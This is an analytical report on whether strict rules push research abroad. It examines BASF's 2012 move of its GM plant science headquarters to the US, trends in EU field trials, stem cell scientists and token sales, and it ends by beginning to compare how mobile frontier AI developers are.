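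News coverage often missed these distinctions. Deutsche Welle's *Giving in?* (2012) first reports that BASF was moving all its GM plant development from Europe to the United States, but later mentions that some posts would go to Berlin and Belgium. BASF promised to strengthen its laboratories in Ghent and Berlin, and Peter Eckes, president of BASF Plant Science, said in ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) that the company was not "pulling out of Europe completely".

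BASF already had a plant biotechnology business at Research Triangle Park, near Raleigh, so it did not have to build a new research centre from nothing. The business had been there since 1998, and the wider BASF site had about 780 employees, according to BASF (2012). A month after announcing the move, the company said it would invest $33 million in research facilities there.

### Did the rules drive BASF out?

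Stefan Marcinowski, the board member responsible for plant biotechnology, blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians. He said it no longer made business sense to invest in crops that only European farmers would grow. Eckes said that "the socio-political climate and the regulatory conditions" gave no sign that BASF could successfully sell GM plants in Europe in the coming years.

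Both men were talking about sales. Neither said that the law prevented BASF from doing research in Europe, and the company's choice of sites suggests that the law did not. BASF planned to expand research in Berlin and nearly close Limburgerhof, although both sites are subject to the same German and EU laws. Eckes explained that Berlin and Ghent had world-class universities and research institutes, even though conditions for growing GM crops in Europe were unfavourable. Laursen's *BASF moves GM crop research to US* reports that Bayer, a German competitor, also distinguished between research and cultivation, and kept its GM research in Ghent.

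Field research was harder, though largely because of protesters. BASF needed European fields to test how its potatoes grew under local conditions. Deutsche Welle reports that opposition in Germany was so strong that test sites needed constant guards, and Laursen mentions sabotage. Alan Dewar, an entomologist and consultant, complained that judges in several European countries were too lenient with people caught destroying trials, according to Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe to the US*. A company facing this problem could reasonably prefer to test crops elsewhere, but looser rules on GM crops would not have stopped the vandalism.

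Moving the headquarters makes more sense as a way for BASF to get closer to the farmers who were buying GM crops than as a way to avoid the EU's market-access rules. The move did not help BASF avoid those rules, and the company planned to keep some regulatory staff for Europe among the 11 remaining posts in Limburgerhof.

Those farmers were mostly outside Europe. The advisory firm Phillips McDougall valued the world market for GM plants at $12 billion and expected it to grow by 5 per cent a year (PotatoPro, *BASF moves unit to US after Europe rebuffs scientific potato*, 2012). BASF was developing maize, soybeans and other crops with the American company Monsanto, and US regulators had approved their drought-tolerant maize only weeks before the announcement. BASF might have moved its headquarters to be near this business even if Amflora had sold well.

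But the attraction of America depended partly on European policy. If the EU had approved GM crops quickly and farmers had planted them widely, Europe might have been one of BASF's main markets too. When BASF made its announcement, only two GM crops had permission for cultivation in the EU, Amflora and a Monsanto maize. A slow procedure can leave a company without a local market, and the company may then move its managers closer to customers elsewhere. European rules probably contributed to the move in this way.

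Separating the effect of the rules from that of public opinion is much harder. Deutsche Welle cites a 2009 estimate that about 80 per cent of Germans opposed altering crops to resist pests or increase yields. Governments that voted against GM crops may have been responding to such voters. Even under a faster procedure, food companies and farmers might have avoided the crops because customers did not want them. Amflora is not a good test of this because BASF intended it for paper and glue, and few people who buy paper ask about the starch in it.

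The timing also suggests that strict rules don't fully explain the move. BASF kept its plant science headquarters in Germany throughout the moratorium and the long wait for approval, then moved it less than two years after the Commission granted it. BASF may have stayed because it hoped that one approval would open the market, and had less reason to wait when the market still looked poor afterwards. This is plausible, but BASF's public statements do not confirm it.

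Industry groups mostly blamed politicians. Carel du Marchie Sarvaas of EuropaBio, which represents biotechnology companies, called the hostile climate a "political failure", according to Laursen. CHEManager's *German Farm Group Regrets BASF's GMO Move To U.S* (2012) reports that the president of Germany's association of farming cooperatives called the transfer "disastrous for Europe" as a location for agricultural industries. Plant scientists told Deutsche Welle that young people might be discouraged from entering the field. If they were right, Europe could lose research over many years even if no more laboratories moved.

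Environmental groups also attributed the move to opposition, but they welcomed it. Adrian Bebb of Friends of the Earth called the decision "a good day for consumers and farmers". In Gen-ethical Network's *Bye-bye BASF Plant Science!* (2012), the German campaigner Christof Potthof called the move an "admission of defeat" after years of campaigning by farmers, consumers and environmentalists. He did not expect BASF to stop developing GM crops elsewhere.

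Potthof also thought that Amflora was a poor product. In a later article, *Bye-bye BASF!*, he recalled a display at BASF's 2010 shareholders' meeting that compared paper made with Amflora starch with ordinary paper. He was unimpressed, and argued that the potato was out of date by the time it reached the market and had never become popular with farmers. The starch companies' appeal in 2008 suggests that there was some demand for it. Potthof is right that it arrived late, though industry groups could fairly reply that the EU caused the delay.

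Whether the move counts as a failure of regulation depends partly on the crop. BASF stopped developing GM potatoes everywhere, so critics who wanted to keep them out of European fields largely got what they wanted. The move did very little for critics who thought GM maize and soybeans were dangerous wherever they grew, because BASF continued that work in the Americas, where much of it was already under way.

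### What happened after the move

About a year later, in January 2013, BASF dropped its EU applications for three potatoes, Fortuna, Amadea and Modena. This time BASF (2013) cited regulation directly, saying it could not justify more investment because of "uncertainty in the regulatory environment and threats of field destructions". The EU had not formally refused any of the three.

The same announcement brought gains and losses for the United States. BASF placed a new project on maize resistant to fungal disease at its headquarters in North Carolina. It also stopped developing a more nutritious maize for animal feed, closed six field sites in the Midwest and cut about 40 posts. Those American cuts followed a review of the company's projects and had little to do with European rules.

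Limburgerhof also remained in BASF's plans. In January 2013 the company still described the site as home to its research platform for fungal resistance in soybeans, on which the new maize project would build. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep only 11 posts there, in functions such as regulation. This may be because the transfers were still under way, since BASF had allowed two years for the cuts. But Limburgerhof was still on the list of research and field sites that BASF intended to keep in 2016.

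In February 2016 BASF announced much larger cuts. It planned to eliminate about 350 of its 700 plant biotechnology research and development posts by the end of the year, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America (BASF, 2016). The company would close sites in Hawaii, Puerto Rico and India and shrink those in North Carolina, Iowa, Berlin, Limburgerhof, Ghent and Brazil. It also dropped the project on fungal resistance in maize that it had given to North Carolina three years earlier.

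BASF said it wanted to concentrate on projects with the best technical and commercial prospects, and did not mention European regulation. Europe therefore lost more posts in the general cutback of 2016 than in the move of 2012. To lose 180 posts in 2016, Europe must still have had at least a quarter of BASF's plant biotechnology researchers and developers four years after the company had supposedly left.

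In 2018 BASF bought seed businesses from Bayer, so its later research sites are a poor guide to the effects of the 2012 decision. If BASF has more plant scientists in Ghent or North Carolina in 2026 than it had in 2016, some of them may have joined through the purchase rather than moved from other BASF sites.

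## Did plant biotechnology as a whole leave Europe?

Plant biotechnology as a whole did not leave Europe. Companies mostly gave up on GM crops for European farmers, and applications for field trials fell from more than 250 a year in the late 1990s to about ten a year two decades later. But a good deal of laboratory research stayed, and many of the lost trials were probably abandoned rather than moved abroad. BASF concentrated its GM work near its American customers but kept laboratories in Europe, which was not unusual.

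### What other companies moved

The closest parallel to BASF is the Swiss company Syngenta. In 2004 it decided to end GM crop research at Jealott's Hill, its research centre west of London, and move the work to North Carolina. The centre was to lose 100 scientists and 30 support staff, according to Farmers Weekly's *Another blow for plant science*. Hirschler (2004) reports in *Syngenta to end biotech crop research in the UK* that the centre employed 900 people and kept its pesticide research. Syngenta also promised about £10 million for a new biology building there.

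Davies reports in *Syngenta plans to transfer GM research to the US* that about two thirds of Syngenta's biotechnology research was already in North Carolina. A company spokesman told Davies that British hostility to GM crops and the difficulty of running field trials in Britain were not "significant drivers" of the move. He said Syngenta wanted its research next to the staff who registered its products, in the strongest market for them. Syngenta still employed hundreds of people in Britain and had reason to be polite about the country, so his denial is not conclusive. In Germany, Syngenta gave up on trials of a disease-resistant wheat after its fields were repeatedly destroyed, SeedQuest reports.

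Syngenta's history also gave it a reason to combine its laboratories. Novartis and AstraZeneca created the company in 2000 by merging their agricultural businesses, and its North Carolina operation dated to 1984, according to NCBiotech's *Syngenta Makes Way for Growth*. A newly merged company with GM laboratories on two continents might well close one of them regardless of the rules.

Syngenta was also cutting research in the United States, where it closed a research institute in California in 2002. A biologist quoted in GMWatch's *Syngenta in retreat* saw similar cost-cutting across the industry. Pesticide research had also become concentrated in fewer places. Syngenta's brochure for the 75th anniversary of Jealott's Hill calls it the industry's last remaining pesticide research site in the United Kingdom, and GM rules cannot explain the loss of the others.

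Monsanto's withdrawal in 2003 is a much weaker example of flight. The American company closed its research centre in Cambridge, with the loss of up to 80 jobs, but said the decision was unrelated to the EU's halt on GM approvals, according to The Independent. It was leaving conventional cereal breeding in Europe, which also affected breeding stations in France and Germany. In a statement published by Scoop, Monsanto said it had bought the business in 1998 largely to develop hybrid wheat, which had not brought the growth it expected. According to *Monsanto retreats from Europe* (Smith, 2003), the European centres did no GM research, and Monsanto was losing a lot of money at the time.

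SeedQuest nevertheless lists Monsanto, DuPont and Bayer among companies that had abandoned biotechnology in England. Bayer still had GM research in Ghent in 2012, so it had not left Europe altogether. Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024) write in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* that Bayer and BASF moved their research centres outside the EU because the European market had rejected GM crops. That overstates the move, since BASF also kept laboratories in Berlin and Ghent.

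### The halt on approvals and the fall in field trials

*A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) reports that a GM crop takes 8 to 12 years to develop. After the laboratory work, scientists grow the plant outdoors in small trials. The trials show whether an inserted gene is stable, how the crop compares with existing varieties and whether it might harm people or the environment. Companies need the results to apply for permission to sell the crop.

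A greenhouse cannot reproduce a region's weather, soil and pests, so a company that wants to sell maize to Spanish farmers has to test it in Spain or somewhere very similar. A company that does not expect to sell a crop in Europe therefore has little reason to test it there.

The EU stopped approving GM crops for planting after October 1998. In June 1999 environment ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend new approvals until the EU had stricter rules, including rules on labelling. Germany and Belgium joined them in 2001, and the halt lasted until 2004. It covered the sale of new GM crops. Field trials remained legal, but companies applied to run far fewer of them.

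Most of the EU figures below come from the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008). The 1998 figure is from a news report that GMWatch reposted as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, the 2001 figure is from Lheureux and Menrad, and the 2012 figure is from Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline*. The US figures are from *Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* (Fernandez-Cornejo, Wechsler and colleagues, 2014).

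| Year | EU field trial applications | US field trial approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 264 | 763 |
| 1998 | 254 | 1,071 |
| 2001 | 61 | 1,083 |
| 2002 | 56 | 1,194 |
| 2005 | 80 | 955 |
| 2006 | 99 | 865 |
| 2007 | 111 | 932 |
| 2012 | 41 (by May) | 665 |

The two columns measure slightly different things. American researchers had to notify the government again each year, while an EU application in the 1990s covered 2.6 years on average. This makes the gap between the columns look larger than it was, but it does not explain why their trends differed so much. From 1998 to 2001, EU applications fell by 76 per cent while US approvals rose by 1 per cent, so a worldwide loss of interest in GM crops cannot account for the European fall.

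These figures also give little sign that companies moved their European trials to America. Annual EU applications fell by 193 over those three years, while annual US approvals rose by 12. US approvals rose further in 2002 but dropped to 813 in 2003. Some trials may have gone to Asia or South America, where Lheureux and Menrad say numbers were growing. But a potato bred for northern Germany is not much use in Brazil, and many projects of that kind probably ended. In a survey by the Commission's research service, two thirds of large agricultural companies said they had cancelled at least one GM project. They blamed unclear rules and the state of the market, according to Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table*. We would need the same figure for American companies to know how unusual this was.

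Public hostility to GM food, as well as the halt, put companies off. Support for GM food in EU surveys had already fallen from 50 per cent in 1996 to 39 per cent in 1999, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020). The comparison with the United States therefore measures the combined effect of the halt and public hostility.

### Recovery and second decline

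CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that the Commission's researchers had predicted a surge in trials before approvals resumed in 2004, but the recovery that followed was modest. Applications in 2007 were 42 per cent of their 1997 level, though they covered a longer period on average, 3.8 years. Multiplying applications by average length gives roughly 690 years of planned trials for 1997 and 420 for 2007, a recovery to about 60 per cent of the 1997 level. About 30 of the 2007 applications were in countries that had joined the EU since 2004, so the older members had recovered less.

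Large companies accounted for most of the recovery. Their share of applications rose from around 35 per cent in 2003 to almost 80 per cent in 2007, while the share from universities and research institutes fell from about half to 15 per cent. The European Commission suggests that smaller organisations may have struggled with the cost of paperwork, monitoring and vandalism, although scientists may also have lost interest in GM crops as the technique became less novel. If cost was the main reason, the rules discouraged university scientists more than the multinational companies that were threatening to leave.

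Trials also became concentrated in Spain. Between 1991 and 2001, France had more than 500 trial applications, Britain 209 and Spain 180. Under the directive that took effect in October 2002, Spain had 162 by the end of 2007, France 73 and Britain 6. Spain requires a new application every year, which inflates its total, but it also had about 43 per cent of EU trial activity when each site is counted once for each year of planned use. Spanish farmers were already growing GM maize, so companies had both trial sites and customers there without leaving the EU.

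The recovery ended in 2010, when applications began to decline, and they averaged only about ten a year from 2014 to 2018, according to Ichim. The EU had no general halt on approvals in those years. France's last GM trial was in 2013 and Germany's had ended by 2017, although neither country had banned them by law. Ricroch and colleagues attribute the German decision to politics and describe France as having a ban in practice.

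US approvals also fell, by 29 per cent between 2007 and 2012. But Fernandez-Cornejo and colleagues found that the numbers of test sites and genetic modifications those approvals covered had grown very rapidly since 2005, so American field research was not shrinking in the same way.

### What stayed in Europe

When Syngenta's plans became known in 2004, Michael Wilson, a plant biologist at Warwick University, predicted that "anyone who isn't about to retire will leave the country." Times Higher Education's *Last biotech moves GM research to US* (2004), which quotes him, also reports that many plant scientists had already left Britain, but gives no number. Mike Gale of the John Innes Centre, a plant research institute, disagreed. He thought applied research might now be difficult in Britain, but said "in terms of fundamental research we are still strong."

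The evidence supports Gale's distinction between laboratory and applied work. In Belgium, where BASF and Bayer kept their laboratories, the authorities approved 168 GM plant trials between 1986 and 2017, according to the Belgian Biosafety Server's *Notification of field trials with GM plants in Belgium*. In Italy, scientists continued to study GM tomatoes, olives and grapevines, although they had lost research funding because of hostile public opinion.

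European scientists also did laboratory research that rarely reached a field trial, so a count of trials would miss most of it. Lheureux and Menrad found that 11 per cent of laboratory projects on GM organisms in the EU were about producing medicines or other health-related substances. But EU researchers applied for only 16 field trials of GM plants that produce such substances between 1991 and 2001, while the United States issued 198 permits for such trials between 1991 and mid-2002. Some of the European projects were probably at too early a stage for a trial.

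Van den Daele and Broer conclude in *Rückblick auf die Grüne Gentechnik in Europa* that restrictive regulation and hostile opinion suffocated plant genetic engineering in Europe. This is close to the truth for commercial GM crops but too strong for laboratory science.

Conventional plant breeding and pesticide research also continued in Europe, though companies moved some of it between sites for their own reasons. Syngenta reduced its British breeding programme when it brought its hybrid seed breeding together at a site in mainland Europe, according to Farmers Weekly's *Syngenta to reduce plant breeding programme in UK*. Baker reports in *Syngenta announces US$130m expansion to UK agricultural research centre* that the company's British site at Jealott's Hill now has 800 scientists, and that the company plans to spend $130 million on a new research centre there.

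### The 2018 ruling on gene-edited plants

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. It can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species, and the resulting mutation may be one that could have occurred naturally. European breeders hoped that the EU's GM rules would not apply to such plants, but on 25 July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that they did. The GM directive exempts plants produced by older ways of causing mutations, such as radiation. The court held that this exemption did not extend to newer techniques.

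Gene-edited plants therefore needed the same official permission as other GM plants for both field trials and sale, as *Regulation of GMO field trials in the EU and new genomic techniques* explains. Plant breeders could do the same laboratory work as before.

Trials of gene-edited plants continued after the ruling. Testbiotech's *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026) counts about 100 in Europe since 2016, including those in Britain. That is about ten a year, far fewer than the GM trials of the 1990s. Most were of maize and potatoes. Testbiotech campaigns for strict regulation of genetic engineering, but its count draws on official registers.

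Ricroch and colleagues found that Belgium, Denmark and Sweden tested gene-edited crops in 2022 and 2023, while France and Germany had no trials of any GM plants, although the same EU directive applied to all five. Each country decides on trials in its own territory, and national politics evidently made a large difference. Ricroch and colleagues also say that French researchers and companies had to move trials to Britain or Argentina, but do not say how many.

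The EU has since agreed to relax its rules. Its new law divides plants produced by new genomic techniques, its term for gene editing and similar methods, into two categories. Plants in the first category have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once the authorities confirm this, the law treats them like conventional plants, although seed bags must carry a label. Plants in the second category have more extensive changes and remain under the GM rules, and member states can still ban farmers from growing them. The law also applies to imported plants, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, so a developer cannot avoid it by working abroad.

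National ministers approved the law in the Council, and the European Parliament adopted it in June 2026, according to WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026). It will apply two years after it enters into force, probably from mid-2028, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi tehnici genomice*.

The law will do little for the kinds of crops that companies once tested most. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce their own insecticide cannot qualify for the first category, even if their genetic changes are small. Herbicide tolerance and insect resistance made up more than half of the traits in EU trial applications from 1991 to 2001. A company that left Europe because it could not sell these crops would have no new reason to return.

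### Have looser rules brought research back?

There is little sign yet that looser rules have brought research back to Europe. The new EU law is too recent to have had an effect, although companies might begin to invest before 2028 in anticipation. The partial recovery after 2004 shows that trials can return when approvals resume. But reopening a laboratory and rehiring its staff is much harder than applying for a trial in Spain, and Syngenta decided to move its GM research out of Britain in the same year the halt ended.

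Britain has gone further than the EU. After leaving the union, it made trials of gene-edited plants easier, and in 2023 it passed a law that separates many of these plants from other GM crops. Researchers there were testing gene-edited barley, wheat and camelina, an oilseed, in 2022 and 2023. By contrast, Britain approved only nine GM plant trials from 2002 to 2009, according to *Transgenic Potatoes for Potato Cyst Nematode Control Can Replace Pesticide Use*. But scientists who had been in Britain all along may have run the new trials. To show that work came back, we would need to know who ran them and where those people had worked before.

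Syngenta's new centre at Jealott's Hill is not good evidence of a return either. The company says the centre will focus on molecular and analytical research, digital technology and AI, and it had kept a large research staff at the site throughout.

Italy allowed field tests of gene-edited plants again in 2023, after what *The history of GM crops in Italy* calls a de facto ban of two decades. In Spain, the American seed company Pioneer planned several trials for 2025, according to *Zwischenbericht 2024 zum Stand Ende 2023* (2025), a report by Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei, a Swiss group opposed to GM crops. Pioneer made those plans before the new EU law existed, and Spain had welcomed trials for decades, so the plans do not show that looser rules attracted the company.

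People in the EU may have become less worried about GM food, but companies did not respond by applying for more trials. In EU surveys cited by Ichim, the share of people worried about GM ingredients in food fell from 63 per cent in 2005 to 27 per cent in 2019, though the surveys may not have asked comparable questions. Companies may have been waiting for the law to change, or they may have lost interest in Europe once their staff and customers were elsewhere.

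Any return of research to Europe may also become harder to measure. Once the EU treats a gene-edited plant as conventional, trials of it may no longer appear in the database of GM trials. The number of recorded trials could then fall even as research grew. Testbiotech already complains that the public can find out very little about the trials Britain has deregulated.

### Companies that made no announcement

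The best-known cases in this debate are known because a company left. When Syngenta cut 130 posts at Jealott's Hill, newspapers reported it and professors predicted an exodus. About 770 people kept working there, but that wasn't considered newsworthy. Closure announcements alone therefore can't show how common closures were.

A fairer test would take every company that did plant biotechnology research in Europe in 1998 and check what research each had there in 2015. It would do the same for American sites, because companies were merging and cutting costs in both places. Syngenta's institute in California would count as an American closure, and Bayer's laboratory in Ghent as a European site that stayed open. The Commission's survey of cancelled projects comes closer to this test than press reports do because it also covered companies that had stayed, but it did not establish whether the cancelled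 work continued elsewhere.

Announcements also miss work that companies quietly dropped or never began. The fall in field trials reflects some of this lost work, so it is better evidence than any list of departures, but it cannot show which projects went abroad.

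## What made these fields able to move?

Stem cell laboratories were easier to move than BASF's plant biotechnology business, yet most American stem cell scientists stayed, while BASF moved the business's headquarters. The main difference was that BASF had more to gain from moving. It had almost no European market for its crops and already had a site near its American customers, whereas the scientists could continue much of their work at home.

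### When moving is worthwhile

A scientist or a company has reason to move when:

value of working abroad − cost of moving > value of the best option at home

A scientist who stays at home can comply with the rule, continue the work by finding a substitute for what the rule restricts, or change field. Only the best of these options matters when deciding whether to move abroad. A scientist who can get state money, for example, has little reason to care how unattractive the other options are.

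The numbers in the following examples are invented. Suppose a scientist values restricted work at home at 2 and unrestricted work abroad at 8, but would subtract 3 for the lost time, the disruption to her family and the colleagues left behind if she moved. Moving is worth 8 − 3 = 5 to her, more than the 2 she gets from staying, so she goes. If her state offers funding that makes work at home worth 6, she stays, even though the job abroad and the drawbacks of moving haven't changed.

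Now take a company that develops GM crops. Its business would be worth 30 abroad and moving would cost 12, so moving is worth 18. It stays while sales to farmers at home are worth 25. If those sales fall to 1, the company could still stay and develop crops for foreign farmers, but this would be worth only 15 because its managers would be far from the customers. So it moves, even though moving costs it four times as much as it costs the scientist.

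BASF had this last option under EU rules. The comparison can also differ between parts of a company. BASF's headquarters gained from moving closer to customers, while its laboratories in Berlin and Ghent would have gained much less and stayed.

Moving is also harder for some people than for others. Imagine 100 scientists with the same values as the first one, but with the burden of moving spread evenly from 0 to 20. Without state funding, the 30 whose burden is below 8 − 2 = 6 leave. With state funding, only the 10 whose burden is below 8 − 6 = 2 leave. We would therefore expect a few departures even where most scientists have a good alternative at home.

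How long people expect the rule to last also matters, because they bear the burden of moving once but benefit every year. If working abroad brings one extra unit of benefit a year and the burden of moving is three units, the rule has to last more than three years to justify the move. The 2001 funding limits lasted seven and a half years, but nobody knew in 2001 that they would. Ederington, Levinson and Minier make the same point about factories in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, where they argue that owners may not think a temporary difference in rules is worth moving for.

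Nobody has measured these values for stem cell scientists or for BASF, and in hindsight one could choose numbers to fit any decision. Traits that an observer could have checked beforehand are more useful.

### What keeps an industry in place

Ederington and his colleagues used data on 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992 to test whether the cost of controlling pollution led the United States to import more of a product. On average, a 20 per cent rise in an industry's environmental costs went with a rise of less than 1 per cent in net imports as a share of the industry's shipments, and the estimate was not statistically significant.

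Ederington and colleagues suspected that this average hid differences between industries. Cement is expensive to transport, so its makers have to stay near their customers. Moving a paper mill requires a large investment in a new plant. Carpet makers may benefit from being close to one another. They found that the industries with the highest pollution control costs tended to be the least mobile, but among polluting industries that could move easily, higher costs had a significant effect on imports. This is evidence about trade, however, and imports can rise without any American factory moving.

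Heavy equipment also does not guarantee that the work will continue, because an owner who cannot move a plant can still close it. In *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied amendments to the US Clean Air Act and found large and persistent falls in employment and sales at the plants and industries that the law directly regulated, partly because plants closed.

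### The traits of the two cases

A university stem cell laboratory usually has a senior scientist and a small team, and the senior scientist can start again elsewhere without bringing everyone. BASF Plant Science had about 840 employees, but it did not need to move them all. Jonathan Bryant, one of its vice presidents, said the decision would add about 60 posts at its North Carolina offices, according to Food Logistics' *BASF Moving Plant Science HQ to RTP*. That is about 7 per cent of its staff and close to the estimate of 62 derived from BASF's European figures. Bryant expected around 100 new posts altogether, including ordinary growth.

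Moving even a small laboratory can be hard on the person who runs it. In Levine's 2005–2006 surveys, laboratory heads with tenure rated their likelihood of leaving about 0.65 points lower on a ten-point scale than those without it. Those aged 56 or over rated it about 1.2 points lower than those aged 35 or under, while working in a state that restricted embryo research raised the rating by roughly as much as this age difference lowered it. In *The mobility of elite life scientists*, Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin (2017) examined 10,051 leading researchers and found that they, especially the mothers, were less likely to move when their children were adolescents. The paper's 2016 draft gives the ages as 14 to 17.

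Stem cell scientists had fewer of these ties than most. In Levine's data, 48 per cent of stem cell laboratory heads had tenure, compared with 72 per cent in other biomedical fields, and 19 per cent were 56 or older, compared with 39 per cent. They should have been easier to attract abroad even without a dispute over funding.

Both cases involved some fixed equipment. BASF (2012) planned nearly 80,000 square feet of new offices, laboratories and greenhouses in North Carolina, and expected construction to run from March 2012 to mid-2013. The cost was small for a company of BASF's size, and part of the money was for insecticide research. A stem cell scientist needs a specialised laboratory, which many universities could provide. Even scientists who stayed faced the expense of a new laboratory if they wanted to use newer stem cell lines, because the 2001 limits required a separate one.

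Funding sources tied scientists to the United States more than equipment did. Azoulay and his colleagues found that scientists with more publications and more NIH funding were more likely to move, but that those with recent NIH funding were less likely to. A plausible explanation is that scientists with strong records get more job offers but are reluctant to accept them while they hold a grant. Stem cell scientists could still hold other NIH grants under the 2001 limits, so most of them had funding to lose by leaving.

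BASF funded its own research and could spend the money in any country, but it needed to expect a return. Bryant said a GM crop takes about 15 years to reach the market. A project begun in 2012 would therefore reach farmers in about 2027, so the company had to guess what European and American farmers would be able to buy by then. A scientist with a three-year grant has much less need to guess that far ahead.

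Collaborators gave most American stem cell scientists a reason to stay and gave BASF a reason to move to the United States. Stem cell laboratory heads told Levine that collaborators would matter most in a decision to move, and most American scientists already had theirs nearby. BASF's most important partner was the American company Monsanto. BASF found useful genes, and Monsanto tested the crops in fields and sold them, according to CHEManager's *BASF to Refocus Plant Biotech R&D*. When BASF cut half of its plant biotechnology research posts in 2016, it did not change its maize and soybean agreement with Monsanto. But the two companies had worked together while BASF Plant Science had its headquarters in Germany, so the partnership made North Carolina attractive but did not require the move.

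BASF had been at Research Triangle Park since 1986. "We had a location here, it was a very successful location," Bryant said when he explained the choice. A scientist, by contrast, normally has no second laboratory abroad and needs a job offer there to move, which most stem cell scientists did not have.

BASF's strongest reason to move to the United States was access to customers and test fields. The company had few buyers in Europe and faced protests there, some with "a touch of violence", according to Bryant. In the United States, he said, BASF could run trials "without interference". Most stem cell scientists, by contrast, worked at universities and had no product to sell. They could publish in the same journals from Boston or Cambridge, England, so a foreign market gave them no reason to leave.

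Neither government tried to stop anyone from leaving. BASF had to hold talks with its employees' representatives. Eurofound (2012), the EU agency that records large job cuts, lists the planned end of the process as 31 December 2013, almost two years after the announcement. Such talks can make a move slower and more expensive, but they did not prevent this one. The two episodes provide no evidence about what happens when a government forbids a departure.

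Stem cell scientists had many alternatives. They could use approved lines, find other funding or work with partners abroad. BASF had no alternative for the crops it had designed for Europe, but it could continue its laboratory research there.

| Trait | Stem cell laboratories | BASF Plant Science |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the unit that must move | Favours moving: one senior scientist and a small team | Mixed: 840 staff, but only about 60 posts had to move |
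| Fixed equipment | Slightly favours staying: specialised, but available at many universities | Favours staying: greenhouses and laboratories, though BASF could easily afford new ones |
| Source of money | Favours staying: other NIH grants remained available | Favours moving: company money that BASF could spend anywhere |
| Collaborators | Mostly favours staying: many were in the United States | Favours moving: Monsanto was in the United States |
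| Existing sites abroad | Favours staying: most scientists had none | Favours moving: a site in North Carolina since 1986 |
| Customers and test fields | Little effect: few scientists sold a product | Strongly favours moving: buyers and safer trial sites in the Americas |
| Legal freedom to leave | Free to go | Free to go after talks with employees' representatives |
| Substitutes at home | Strongly favours staying: approved lines, other money, foreign partners | Mixed: none for the European crops, but laboratory research could continue |

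### Why the portable laboratories stayed

Adding up the table's entries would be misleading because one strong reason can outweigh several weak ones. BASF had more to move than any stem cell scientist but also much more to gain from moving. Ease of moving is decisive only when the benefits and drawbacks of moving are nearly equal.

The rise in moves to California after Proposition 71 suggests that some scientists would move for a good enough offer, which counts against the objection that they simply dislike moving and would have stayed whatever the rules were. But a scientist who goes from Michigan to California needs no visa and can still apply to the NIH, so we can't tell how many would have accepted a similar offer from Singapore.

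Two cases are also too few to show how much each of the eight traits contributed. Other companies add a little evidence. Syngenta made a similar move to North Carolina, but Bayer kept GM research in Ghent, so losing a local market evidently did not force a company to move its laboratories.

### Token sales, which cost very little to move

Some activities have almost none of the ties in the table. In an initial coin offering, a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens online to buyers around the world. The start-up may need little more than a website, some software and a legal address. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the tokens of one venture, the DAO, were securities. The commission made no new law, but other sellers now had reason to expect enforcement.

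In the preprint *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026) looked for a shift in where these sales took place. They sorted 2,276 token sales from 2014 to 2021 into eight world regions and used difference-in-differences to compare Europe with the other seven before and after July 2017. They estimate that Europe gained about 14 sales a month relative to the other regions. The increase appeared soon after the commission's report and persisted, and they found no sign that Europe was diverging from the other regions beforehand.

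This estimate makes the shift look larger than it probably was. Europe went from an average of 2.6 sales a month to 18.7, an increase of 16.1. The other seven regions together went from 3.5 to 18.8, an average increase of only 2.2 per region. Subtracting 2.2 from 16.1 gives the estimate of 14. But token sales were booming everywhere, and a region that starts with many sales will gain more in a boom than one that starts with almost none.

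Proportional growth is a fairer comparison. Monthly sales grew 7.2-fold in Europe and 5.4-fold in the rest of the world. Europe therefore had about 32 per cent more sales, or four to five more a month, than if it had grown at the same rate as everywhere else. Sharma and colleagues also ran a model of proportional change, which implies the same percentage. Europe's share of all sales rose from 43 to 50 per cent.

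It is unclear whether the extra sales came from the United States. When the researchers ran their test on North America as if it were the affected region, its sales had risen by 1.3 a month more than the average for the other regions. If sellers had left in large numbers, we would expect a relative fall. North American sales might have grown even faster without the commission's report, but the study does not follow individual sellers, so it cannot show whether any moved.

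Sharma and colleagues had only eight regions to compare, and they acknowledge that changes in the market or in other countries' rules could instead explain the timing. Some European countries were also trying to attract token sales. When the researchers left out six popular locations, including Switzerland, Malta and the United Kingdom, their estimate fell from about 14 extra sales a month to 5.7.

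The data also provide little evidence about relocation. The researchers assigned each sale to the country where the seller was legally registered or, if they couldn't find that, to the country of its stated headquarters. A founder could register a company in Switzerland, keep writing the software in California, and count as a European seller.

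## Do frontier AI developers share those traits?

Frontier AI developers share some of the traits that make research easy to move, but they need far more equipment than a stem cell laboratory or a seed company. Their staff could move abroad, and they could easily send copies of their models there. But most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and a large new data centre usually takes one to two years to build and costs tens of billions of dollars. The US government may also be able to stop a company from leaving, although this is untested. China's government forced the reversal of an American company's takeover of the start-up Manus, even though Manus had already moved to Singapore.

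### Staff, code and model weights

The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year (summarised in Fortune, 2026). Estimates for Anthropic differ widely. Palazzolo's *Anthropic* gives around 3,000 employees in May 2026, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 4,747 for June.

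Both companies are several times larger than BASF Plant Science, which had about 840 employees, but we can't tell from total headcount how many people a company would need to move abroad to keep training frontier models. BASF moved only about 60 posts out of Europe, and an AI developer would not have to move everyone either. OpenAI's new hires include sales and product staff as well as researchers.

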